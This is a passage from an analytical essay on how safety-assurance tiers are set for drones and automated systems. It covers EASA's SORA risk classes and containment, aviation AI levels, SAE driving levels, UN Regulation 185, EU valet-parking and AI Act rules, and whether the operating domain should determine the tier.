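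Operating conditions have a large effect on the second factor. As with the shuttles on the two campuses, if ten times as many people are below the route, losses of control have to be ten times rarer. Each step up in SAIL corresponds to roughly a tenfold reduction in losses of control. EASA associates SAIL IV with fewer than one per 10,000 flight hours, SAIL V with fewer than one per 100,000 and SAIL VI with fewer than one per million. At SAIL VI, operations would just about meet the ground target even if every loss of control killed someone.

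These rates explain the spacing of the tiers, but operators do not usually have to measure them. EASA describes the SAIL as "not quantitative" and as representing a set of requirements, and operators have to show that they comply with those requirements.

### Volumes and buffers

The operator first describes the flight and draws nested spaces around it. In an invented example, a drone 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second inspects power lines beyond its pilot's sight.

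The innermost space, the flight geography, is where the drone normally flies, for example up to a height of 100 metres. Around it is a contingency volume, for when something has gone wrong but the crew can still bring the drone back or land it. Together they form the operational volume, which in this example reaches 120 metres. On the ground, a risk buffer surrounds the operational volume, and a drone that leaves the volume should come down inside the buffer. By default, the buffer is at least as wide as the operational volume is high, so at least 120 metres here. A fixed-wing drone may glide further than that, so an authority can ask for a calculation of its glide path instead.

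The operational volume is the geographical part of the drone's ODD. In SORA, the people below and the aircraft nearby help set the tier. Weather limits are also part of the ODD, but they restrict the approval without affecting the tier. The designer states these limits in the flight manual, and two of the safety objectives described below require that the crew can check them and that the drone can cope with the conditions the manual allows.

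### Ground risk

The ground risk class depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the population density beneath it. SORA has five columns for size and speed. The smallest covers drones up to 1 metre across with a top speed of up to 25 metres per second, the next goes up to 3 metres and 35 metres per second, and the largest goes up to 40 metres and 200 metres per second. A drone has to fit both limits of its column, so the example drone falls in the 3-metre column. If its designer raised the top speed to 36 metres per second, it would move into the 8-metre column and its ground risk class would rise by one everywhere.

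The relevant speed is the highest one the designer allows a pilot to command, even if the operator always flies more slowly, because a drone that is out of control may exceed the operator's limit.

The operator uses the population density of the most crowded part of the whole footprint, including the buffer. A footprint covering ten kilometres of forest and one hamlet is therefore assigned the hamlet's density. In the 3-metre column, the class is 3 below 5 people per square kilometre and rises by one for each tenfold increase in density. The class is 1 over a "controlled ground area", where the operator makes sure that no uninvolved person is present.

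Operators can then claim credit for mitigations. Each point off the class stands for a cut of about 90% in the risk.

| Mitigation | Points off the ground risk class |
|---|---|
| People are sheltered, for example indoors | 1 or 2 |
| Restrictions on where and when the drone flies | 1 or 2 |
| Crew watch the ground during the flight | 1 |
| A softer impact, for example with a parachute | 1 or 2 |

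Larger reductions in the ground risk class require stronger evidence. The first three mitigations together cannot lower it below the class of a controlled ground area, because such an area already has no people at risk.

### Air risk

The air risk class runs from a to d and reflects how often a drone would meet crewed aircraft. The operator determines it using a decision tree based on altitude, whether air traffic control manages the airspace, whether an airport is nearby, and whether the land below is urban or rural. If the authority has published a map of collision risk, the operator uses the map instead.

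Class a covers airspace where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, such as a reserved block or the few metres next to a tall obstacle. EASA mentions parts of northern Sweden as another possible example. In class b, an encounter with a crewed aircraft is unlikely but not negligible, and class d is the busiest airspace.

Here too, operators can lower the class, for example by flying at quiet times. Keeping the drone in sight of the pilot or an observer lowers it by one, though never to class a. Operators need a way to detect and avoid other aircraft to address any remaining collision risk, and the requirements are stricter in higher classes. In class b at low altitude, they may need to do little more than descend rapidly to a height where no crewed aircraft should be.

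### One drone in six places

A table combines the two classes into a SAIL. In effect, each class corresponds to a SAIL, and the higher of the two applies. Ground classes up to 2 correspond to SAIL I, class 3 to SAIL II, and so on up to class 7 and SAIL VI. Air classes a, b, c and d correspond to SAILs I, II, IV and VI. A flight that is risky in both respects is therefore in no higher a tier than one equally risky in only one.

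The example drone flies in air class b, without ground mitigations. Its tier then depends entirely on who lives below.

| People per square km | Typical area | Ground risk class | SAIL | Evidence for the drone's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | Forest, desert, large fields | 3 | II | Designer's statement may suffice |
| Under 50 | Small farms | 4 | III | Designer's statement may suffice |
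| Under 500 | Houses on large plots | 5 | IV | Verification report from EASA |
| Under 5,000 | Suburbs | 6 | V | Type certificate from EASA |
| Under 50,000 | City centres | 7 | VI | Type certificate from EASA |
| Over 50,000 | Dense crowds | 8 | None | Outside SORA |

The drone is the same in every row. In the first row a signed statement may be enough, while the fifth requires a type certificate, which is the approval that authorities give to an airliner's design.

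The rows of the table would differ less in busier airspace. The first three would all be SAIL IV in class c, and in class d the drone would need a type certificate even to fly over uninhabited desert.

A highly reliable parachute could lower the tier. Over a suburb, it would reduce the ground risk class from 6 to 4 and bring the operation from SAIL V down to SAIL III. The operator would then no longer need a type certificate for the whole drone, but EASA would have to verify the parachute, because any impact mitigation that earns the full credit needs a report from EASA. This seems sensible, because the safety case would then depend on the parachute.

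### What each tier changes

The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 operational safety objectives. They cover the competence of the operator and designer, maintenance, the radio link, procedures, crew training and fitness, protection against human error, and the weather. For each objective, the SAIL either requires a low, medium or high level of "robustness" or does not require the operator to show compliance.

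A measure's robustness is the lower of its integrity, which is how well it reduces the risk, and its assurance, which is how certain anyone can be of that reduction. An excellent maintenance programme has low robustness if the only evidence for it is the operator's word, and so does a poor programme that an inspector has checked thoroughly.

In general, an operator can meet a low level of assurance by declaring that the measure is good enough, though the authority may ask for the evidence later. At the medium level, the declaration must refer to the evidence, and the operator must submit it unless the operator followed a method published by EASA. At the high level, the authority or a body it has designated verifies the claim before the drone flies.

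Counting the entries in EASA's table shows how the burden grows.

| SAIL | Not required | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| III | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| IV | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| VI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The objective for operating procedures is the first to reach the high level, at SAIL III, well before most objectives for the drone's design. In the lower tiers, the method relies more on what the crew does than on how the drone works.

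The system safety objective illustrates how requirements increase with the SAIL. At SAIL III, the designer must minimise hazards from failures that will probably happen during the drone's life. At SAIL IV, the designer must also have a strategy for detecting and managing failures. At SAIL V and VI, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and the designer must follow a recognised standard when developing software whose errors could contribute to the worst outcomes.

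The reviewer also changes with the SAIL. National authorities approve operations, while EASA is responsible for drone design and becomes routinely involved only from SAIL IV. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes the design evidence up to SAIL III as mostly declarations. At SAIL I or II, the national authority may approve a flight within the pilot's sight by validating the operator's table of how it meets each requirement, without receiving the operations manual.

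### Why a lower tier can need stronger containment

An operation's SAIL depends on the people under the operational volume and its buffer. A drone that flies away can reach people outside that area, and containment is the set of measures that prevent this.

The operator assesses the surrounding land out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, but at least 5 km and at most 35 km. At 30 metres per second, that distance is 5.4 km. The operator uses the area's average population density, not its highest, because SORA assumes that a runaway drone heads in a random direction. For the 3-metre column, with no credit for people being indoors, the required levels are as follows.

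| SAIL | Surroundings average under 500 people per square km | Under 5,000 | Under 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Low | Medium | High |
| III | Low | Low | Medium |
| IV to VI | Low | Low | Low |

A crowd of more than 40,000 within 1 km of the operational volume can also raise the level, so the operator has to check for events such as football matches and concerts.

The containment requirement falls as the tier rises because operators at higher tiers have to provide more evidence that their drones are reliable. Suppose the example drone flies over empty fields at the edge of a city. At SAIL II, its operator has had to show very little about its reliability. Judging by the test hours that EASA accepts as evidence, the agency would tolerate one loss of control in 100 flight hours. That rate is acceptable over a field but not over a housing estate, so the operator has to use containment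 to keep the drone from straying over one. At SAIL V, the operator has already provided the evidence needed to fly over suburbs, so the chance that the drone strays into one adds little risk.

Low containment requires either that no probable single failure can take the drone out of its operational volume or that the drone leaves that volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours. Medium containment adds that no single failure, however improbable, can take it beyond the buffer. A separate system can, for example, meet this requirement by ending the flight as soon as the drone crosses the boundary. High containment lowers the permitted rate of leaving the operational volume to once in 10,000 flight hours, and EASA must verify the design whatever the SAIL. An operator flying over fields at the edge of a city could therefore need a report from EASA for the containment system but only a statement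 for most of the drone.

The operator can also avoid strong containment by meeting the requirements of a higher SAIL or by moving the flight. EASA tells operators not to add unused areas to the operational volume just to change the make-up of the surrounding land.

### Wide bands and small squares

The density bands are so wide that the number of people at risk can vary more within a tier than between two flights on either side of a threshold. At 49 people per square kilometre, the example drone is at SAIL III and needs a designer's statement, but at 51 it is at SAIL IV and needs a report from EASA. It stays at SAIL IV up to 499, with almost ten times as many people at risk. Any scheme with tiers has thresholds, though, and six tiers are probably as many as operators and officials can manage.

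The population density compared with these thresholds depends on the size of the squares on the map. Cernan, Denele and Markert, two from the consultancy Egis and one from the drone operator FlyingBasket, pointed this out before EASA adopted the text. A house with four residents, alone in a square with 1 km sides, gives a density of 4 people per square kilometre. In a square with 200-metre sides, the same house gives 4 ÷ 0.04 = 100 people per square kilometre. SORA recommends the smaller squares for flights up to about 150 metres high, and the most crowded square determines the class.

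In the example from Cernan and colleagues, the busiest square contained one house with five people, or 125 people per square kilometre. A drone in the 3-metre column and air class b was rated SAIL IV. They write that the same operation would have been SAIL III under version 2.0.

Under a proposed optional correction, the operator would average the population density of the most crowded square with that of its eight neighbours. If the result fell into a lower band, the class would drop by one. For a lone house with five people, the average over the nine squares is 5 ÷ 0.36, or about 14 people per square kilometre, which is well below 50. The step is optional because averaging can also raise the figure when a village lies just outside the footprint.

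Both companies stand to gain from easier approvals, but their arithmetic is correct, and the assessed risk of flying over a house should not rise just because the map uses smaller squares. Their proposed fix, averaging over a block 600 metres wide, is less convincing. A drone that fails at a height of 120 metres should come down within about 120 metres, so a 200-metre square is close to the size of the area at risk. Cernan and colleagues themselves object that 1-km squares count people the drone could never reach, and the wider block brings back some of that problem.

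The underlying disagreement is about whose risk matters. SORA states its target per flight hour, and if the drone spends 1% of its flight near the house, its average risk per flight hour is far below the figure for the busiest square. But the empty fields along the rest of the route don't make the family in the house any safer. Using the highest density protects them but overstates the risk of the flight as a whole.

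EASA kept the 200-metre squares and did not add the correction. Its consultation drew 855 comments, and most commenters wanted the text to stay close to the international version. EASA therefore deferred suggested improvements until the work on SORA 3.0.

When no acceptable map exists, operators may use verbal descriptions of population density, but these don't quite match the numerical bands either. The band below 50 people per square kilometre includes residential areas with plots of about 16,000 square metres. A square kilometre holds 62 such plots, so its density would stay below 50 only if the plots averaged fewer than one resident each. An operator using the descriptions could therefore get SAIL III where one using a map would get SAIL IV.

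Census-based maps count people where they live, so, as EASA notes, they typically show commercial and industrial areas as unpopulated. Authorities can correct this by assigning such areas a high density. An operator who then shows that an industrial estate is empty on Sundays may be able to claim more than the usual two points of credit for flying then.

### Challenging a class

An operator who thinks a class is wrong has several ways to contest it, most of them before the SAIL is final:

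- **Density:** The operator can offer satellite images, site visits or local knowledge to show that the official map is inaccurate. The authority decides whether to accept them.
- **Size and speed:** The five columns are approximations. The operator can calculate the area in which a particular drone would hit people, using a published model and a tool on EASA's website, and then use the column that matches the result.
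- **Ground risk class:** More generally, the operator may make the case for a different class from the one in the table. The mathematics behind the table is public, in an annex by JARUS that EASA recommends only to operators with advanced skills.
- **Air risk class:** A separate procedure allows for local airspace that is quieter than its category suggests.
- **Track record:** An operator can start at a low SAIL and use hours flown without a loss of control to justify a higher one.

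The authority may also raise an air risk class if local conditions, such as an air show, undermine the assumptions behind the table. If the ground risk class remains above 7 after mitigation, the operator has to change the plan or apply in the certified category.

EASA advises operators to agree on the class with the authority before collecting most of the evidence. This is good advice because the outcome of a dispute over one hamlet can determine whether the project needs a report from EASA. According to EASA's *The Innovative Air Mobility Hub eSORA User Guide* (2025), many applications contain errors or omissions, and EASA has built an online tool that does the main calculations.

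These procedures let operators argue about their tier, which a fixed list of risky uses would not allow, and they favour operators who can afford to do so.

### What the objectives require of a learned component

The inspection drone might use a neural network to recognise and avoid wires. SORA's tiers specify how reliable the whole operation needs to be, and that requirement still applies when a component is learned, because crashing into a wire counts as a loss of control whatever the cause.

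The objectives give less guidance on what would count as evidence for the network. None of the 17 is specifically about training data, coverage of the ODD or a model's accuracy. At SAIL II, the operator doesn't normally have to show compliance with the objective on system safety, except for novel or complex features with which the designer has little experience. A neural network could well be such a feature. In that case, the designer must design the equipment to minimise hazards from probable failures, but the evidence can be a statement with a simple written justification, functional diagrams and a description of how the system works. For a network trained on images, such a description would reveal little about which wires the network misses.

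SAIL III adds an assessment of what happens when each function fails. EASA defines a failure as the loss of a function or a malfunction, after which a part "can no longer function as intended", and adds that errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves. A designer could therefore assess a dead camera, a crashed processor and a lost radio link without considering a neural network that runs normally but misses a wire against a low sun. A strict authority could count the missed wire as a malfunction. The definition supports either reading, which is awkward because the designer makes the declaration at this tier.

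The system safety objective requires a recognised software standard only at SAIL V and VI, while containment requires one at the medium and high levels. Conventional software standards rely heavily on tracing code back to written requirements. The individual weights of a neural network have no such requirements, so even at the highest tiers it is unclear how a designer should comply. EASA's separate guidance for machine learning sets its levels on other grounds.

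Two parts of SORA suit learned components better. Up to SAIL III, a designer can support a claim of reliability with test flights, without anyone needing to know how the software works. At SAIL III, this takes 3,000 hours without a loss of control. EASA requires the flights to fully represent the operator's real operations and to include the limits of what the drone may do. Containment also suits learned components, because a separate system that ends the flight at the boundary works however the learned component fails, provided it does not depend on that component. It does not protect people inside the boundary.

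The provision for building up a track record needs more care when a drone has a learned component. In EASA's example, an operator flies 3,000 hours at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre, and may then move to SAIL III and areas with up to 5,000, with all other conditions unchanged. For a conventional autopilot that steers by satellite navigation, the main difference between farmland and a suburb is the number of people below. A neural network that steers by camera also has to handle roofs, cables, shadows and cranes that it rarely encountered during the 3,000 hours over fields. EASA does require the operator to show that the denser area brings no new hazards or that tests or analysis have dealt with them, and meeting that condition would be most of the work for a drone with a learned component.

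## Approval schemes where the domain sets limits and another factor sets the tier

SORA sorts drone flights largely by what lies beneath them. Schemes that deal directly with AI or automated driving mostly use other factors, such as the harm a failure could do, how much of the work a human still does, or what people use the system for. The new UN rules for automated driving hardly sort systems at all. In these schemes, the ODD limits where an approved system may run and determines what its tests must cover. The schemes can be compared by what sets the tier, what the ODD limits, who checks the evidence, and what happens when a developer wants a wider ODD.

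### Aircraft: who does the work and how bad a failure would be

EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0 (May 2023) sorts AI by its relationship to the person using it. EASA (2026) sets out the four levels in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The last column below adds invented examples based on collision avoidance.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts recordings of past near misses |
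| 1 | AI assists a human who decides | Advises the pilot to climb |
| 2 | AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Starts the climb while the pilot watches and can override it |
| 3 | AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Climbs with nobody watching |

The last three systems could have the same ODD, including altitudes and closing speeds, but their developers would have to prove different things. At Level 1, the developer has to show that pilots understand the advice and can act on it in time, while at Level 3 there is no pilot who could ignore bad advice.

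The level can also make an ODD more or less realistic. The ODD for VCAS, the climb-or-descend network, assumes a pilot reaction time of 0 seconds, which is nearly right for an autopilot that follows the advice at once. In this respect, the ODD would suit a Level 3 system better than the Level 1 system it was meant for.

EASA wants the assurance effort to match both the degree of reliance on the AI and the safety risk, which the level doesn't measure. Aviation engineers have long classified each failure by its effect, from no safety effect through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic, and they demand more rigorous development as the effect gets worse. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, while the usual limit for a major one is once in 100,000. A learned component takes on the requirements of the function it serves.

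EASA's concept paper on machine learning includes use cases for a system that guides landings by camera and one that suggests radio frequencies to the pilot. Both could run on the same flight and in the same weather. A wrong frequency would usually delay the crew by a few seconds, but wrong guidance just above the runway could destroy the aircraft.

The ODD also affects severity. On a clear day, a pilot can see the runway and notice that the landing guidance is wrong, but in fog the pilot may have nothing to compare it with, so the same error could be classed as more severe. A developer who adds fog to the ODD may therefore need stronger evidence for the whole function, as well as extra tests in fog.

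Whatever class applies, the developer has to show that the evidence covers the ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes two EASA objectives that contribute to this, DM-08 and LM-16. Applicants must show that their data represent the ODD and that verification leaves no gaps in it. EASA suggests dividing the ODD into small boxes, each with a narrow range for every attribute, and checking the amount of data and the model's stability in each. But *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't specify how to quantify completeness or representativeness, so an applicant who knows how serious a failure would be may still not know how much data is enough.

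EASA also applies the idea of reliance to software tools. A tool may need no qualification if somebody independently verifies everything it produces, but if engineers use its output in safety work without checking it, EASA thinks the tool should be qualified to a level that fits the risk. The tool's operating conditions could be the same in both cases.

As of late 2026, EASA has not turned this framework into binding rules. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not definitive. The agency can still apply it to an individual project, for example through a certification review item, which records how an applicant will meet the requirements. EASA published detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and a proposed third issue of the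 concept paper on 3 June 2026. In September 2026, it still presented both as proposals and referred to future rulemaking, so a company that wants to put a neural network in a cockpit has to work with the existing guidance, these proposals and the ordinary certification rules.

### What separates Level 4 from Level 5 on the road

SAE Levels 4 and 5, the two highest levels of driving automation, differ only in whether the system has ODD limits. *The Road to Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives the definitions that SAE shares with ISO. At both levels, the system does all the driving and handles its own fallback, without needing a user to step in. Level 4 automation is "ODD-specific", and Level 5 is unconditional.

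In practice, "unconditionally" means that a Level 5 car should be able to drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could, within its region of the world. It may still have to stop in a whiteout or at a flooded road, because a human would have to stop too.

A Level 4 feature can have a very small ODD. A car that parks itself in one garage and a taxi that drives itself around a whole city can both be Level 4. Adding ten cities to the taxi's ODD would leave it at Level 4, and only removing all limits would make it Level 5.

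The same software can be more dangerous on average at a higher level. Suppose a car's software has one crash per 2 million miles on dry or wet roads and one per 100,000 miles in snow. A Level 4 car that uses this software and doesn't drive in snow has 0.5 crashes per million miles. If its developer removes every limit, making it a Level 5 car, and 5% of its driving is then in snow, the average rises to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.975 crashes per million miles, almost double. The Level 5 car is more useful because it completes journeys that the Level 4 car would refuse, but some of those journeys are dangerous.

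The levels do have a legal use in separating driver assistance from automated driving. UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, explains that only systems at Levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage from driving, because only they can manage every situation reasonably expected within their ODD. A driver who uses an assistance system stays responsible for controlling the car, however well the system steers.

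### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems under two treaties with different members. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains the same technical requirements but belongs to a 1998 agreement, under which each country has to bring them into its own law.

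Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July describes it as a draft that will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The treaty has 62 members, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so 13 objections would stop the regulation. That is unlikely, because more than half of the members took part in the June vote, all in favour. The regulation should therefore take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of roughly one month, which doesn't match the official notice.

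The global technical regulation binds countries more loosely. Each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. A country that finds it can't do so must tell the forum why. The United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which have to be specific and objective, and much of the UN text is not.

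The UN rules have no assurance tiers, so a campus shuttle and a motorway lorry must meet the same safety standard. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the rules "use-case agnostic", with uniform performance requirements. According to Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, the central requirement is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

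The manufacturer is partly responsible for working out what a competent and careful driver would do. In draft guidance on the rules, listed by the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, this driver is a general point of comparison, and manufacturers should explain how they apply it, including any differences between countries.

Manufacturers have to describe the ODD's geographical limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to Sidley's summary of the draft. These are broadly the attributes in the ISO taxonomy. In May 2026 an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Other experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some wondered whether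 a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question.

Approval depends mainly on a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. The manufacturer must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that its simulation is credible.

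According to the paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the safety case must explain how the manufacturer chose its scenarios to give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and it must include the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that judgement. Assessors look at the combined coverage of all types of testing. They should count a safety case as robust only if the tests also cover conditions at and beyond the ODD's boundaries, so a developer that excludes snow from the ODD still has to include it in testing.

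The regulation requires real-world testing as one type of evidence, so miles driven count, though a large total does not replace covering the right conditions. Foretellix quotes the paragraphs that set this requirement but claims that miles driven are not evidence. The company sells software for measuring coverage, and this claim is one example of how it reads the regulation in a way that suits its product.

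The regulation gives no number for "reasonable" coverage. The manufacturer proposes the measure and the target, and the approval authority decides whether they are good enough. That is probably unavoidable when one text covers shuttles, lorries and taxis. But under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, so the most lenient authority could set the standard for all of them. The forum is trying to prevent this with a guidance document and with workshops where authorities can compare their interpretations. The document is expected to reach a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Some requirements in the regulation have no matching instructions for assessors, according to a British paper from September 2026, also listed by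 GlobalAutoRegs.

The closest the rules come to tiers is a division of features into two kinds, described in *The UN GTR for ADS* by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. An ADSF-1 feature relies on a fallback user, a person who must take over when the system asks. It must check that this person is ready before handing over control, and if the person doesn't respond, it must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a controlled stop. An ADSF-2 feature has no fallback user and must always reach that condition by itself. Because the division depends on who is available to drive, two features with the same ODD can be of different kinds.

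After approval, the manufacturer must still monitor its vehicles on the road, report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*) to the authorities, and use what it learns to revise its hazard analysis. The vehicles must also record safety-related data. Monitoring gives the manufacturer another chance to find an attribute it left out of the ODD, such as the height of the sun.

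The forum has planned a second phase, with its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs includes the ODD description, system updates and end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Japan has raised concerns that such systems make it hard to see why a car acted as it did or to find the cause of an accident. The working group has until January 2029 to submit its proposals.

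### The EU's exception for car parks

Since 2022, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has let national authorities in the EU approve the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle. Germany's authority, the KBA, first needs a certificate that the manufacturer's safety management system complies, according to its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*. The approvals have been for small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type in the EU each year.

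The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which took effect on 24 March 2026, is a step toward lifting that limit for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off point to a parking space and back. The Commission considers the technology ready for mass production but added technical requirements suited to driving at very low speed in parking areas.

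Of the road schemes described here, this comes closest to a domain setting the tier, since a car confined to parking areas can qualify for unlimited production while a driverless city taxi can't. The parking car doesn't get lighter safety requirements. Its top speed is 30 km/h, or less if the manufacturer judges the car park too narrow. A clause that overrides the general regulation's criteria for critical situations requires it to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. The low speed makes this stricter requirement more realistic. With firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 6 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 16 metres from 50 km/h, excluding reaction time.

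The manufacturer picks the relevant tests from a list according to the ODD, and the approval authority sets the pass marks and can add more tests. Several tests use the "smallest relevant object", which testers place in the car's path, for example behind a bend or at the foot of a ramp. The regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature "is able to detect and react to", and the manufacturer specifies its size. Under a literal reading of this definition, a system that can't detect a crawling toddler could pass if tested with a larger object. The requirement to avoid all collisions still applies, and an authority should insist on a small enough object, but a definition based on what children do in car parks would be better.

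The regulation also allows a car that seems to have left its ODD only because of a brief error in its estimated position to carry on once it has confirmed that it is still inside. It requires the operating manual to contain a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. A garage owner who wants to open a new level would need to go through that process before the cars could use it.

### What a declaration commits a manufacturer to in China

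GB/T 45312-2025, under which Chinese manufacturers declare the conditions they allow, is a recommended national standard, as the prefix "GB/T" shows. A declaration under it is therefore not an approval, and the standard alone doesn't require manufacturers to make a declaration. But under China's standardisation law, a manufacturer that publicly states that it follows the standard must meet it.

A declaration could still matter a great deal after a crash, because a court would probably consider it. A manufacturer that marked heavy rain as allowed will find it hard to blame the rain. If it marked heavy rain as not allowed and the car kept driving through it, the car failed to do what the standard requires in a forbidden condition. In either case, who pays depends on other law.

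The binding obligations come from a separate standard, GB 44721:2026, which covers vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. China published it on 30 July 2026, and according to GlobalAutoRegs it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the fallback user of a Level 3 system fails to take over, the system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. China's representative at the UN said the national rules are based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. Here too, the level determines which duties apply, and the ODD declaration describes where the feature can be used.

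### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers AI in general and has no ODD. Its nearest equivalent is the "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends for a system, including the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Those conditions could include physical ones, but the Act's tiers depend on the use.

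A camera system that counts cyclists at a junction is unlikely to be high-risk under the Act if a city uses it for an annual traffic survey. If the same system becomes a safety component in managing road traffic, such as by holding a light red until cyclists have cleared the junction, it falls within one of the listed high-risk uses, even though its operating conditions have not changed. Moving the traffic-light system from Seville to a Finnish town with long, dark winters would leave it in the same tier, although it might miss many more cyclists.

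Operating conditions still affect the evidence that providers need. Providers of high-risk systems must use data that take account of the geographical, contextual and behavioural setting where the system is meant to be used. They must also tell users how accurate the system is and in what circumstances it may create risks. So the data and instructions should cover the Finnish winter, even though it doesn't affect the tier. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider.

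For aircraft and cars, the EU AI Act applies mostly through the laws that already govern them. For example, it amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act sets separate obligations for general-purpose AI models.

The dates have changed since the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, according to a headline shown beside *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) by ERTICO, a European transport technology partnership. The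 exact dates in the amended Act may differ from those proposed, because Parliament and the member states could change the proposal before adopting it.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What sets the tier | What the ODD limits | Who checks | If the ODD widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI guidance | Division of work with the human, and severity of failure | Where the component may work, and the data it needs | EASA | A design change, which needs new evidence |
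| UN Regulation No. 185 | No tiers, but different duties with and without a fallback user | Where the feature may drive, and which scenarios to test | National approval authority | The safety case has to cover the new conditions |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The use, such as valet parking | Where the vehicle may drive, and which tests apply | National approval authority | For valet parking, the manufacturer's process for planned changes |
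| EU AI Act | Intended purpose | No ODD, only conditions of use | Often the provider | A new purpose may bring the system into the high-risk tier |

None of these schemes sets an AI system's tier by its ODD alone. SORA comes closest, but its tiers also depend on the drone's size and speed, and it isn't specific to AI.

### Whether the tier should depend on the domain

The main argument for setting the tier separately from the domain is that some systems are dangerous even in mild conditions. A landing system that fails on a calm, clear day can still kill everyone on board. If limiting it to good weather and empty sky lowered its tier, the developer could supply weak evidence despite that risk. Autonomy raises a similar concern, because a system that acts unsupervised needs better evidence than one that advises an alert expert, even when both work in easy conditions.

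Setting the tier separately from the ODD also makes the tier more stable. An ODD may change every few months as a developer adds streets or hours of operation. If each change could move the product into another tier, the developer and the authority would often have to reclassify it. They would also have more disputes, since a developer could try to define the ODD so that it falls just short of a threshold.

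However, a tier is easy to misread when it is given without its conditions. A buyer can't tell from "Level 4" on a brochure whether the car can drive itself outside a parking garage. The label "Approved under Regulation No. 185" will cover vehicles with very different ODDs. Buyers and passengers are likely to remember only the label, and so may a city council choosing between two shuttle companies.

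Tiers based only on severity can also hide differences in exposure. The shuttles on the two campuses could cause the same worst injury, so they would be in the same tier, but those on the south campus need far more failure-free testing because there are many more pedestrians there. A regulator could set the allowed failure rate within each tier according to exposure, but then developers could no longer tell from the tier how much evidence to collect.

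The arguments for separating the domain from the tier seem stronger when setting the minimum tier. A system that could cause great harm should be in a high tier, and favourable operating conditions should lower that tier only if they reduce the harm or its likelihood. Restricting a car to speeds below 30 km/h in a car park can therefore justify a lower tier, but clear skies usually don't justify one for an aircraft.

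The domain and the tier can't be completely separated, though, because the severity of a failure depends on where it happens. The campus shuttle needs separate hazard analyses for 15 mph and 25 mph, and it may belong in a higher tier at the higher speed. An authority that sets tiers by severity should therefore reassess the tier whenever a wider ODD allows higher speeds, more people or worse visibility. It doesn't need to when the developer only adds another quiet street. The approval certificate should state the ODD next to the tier so that readers see both.

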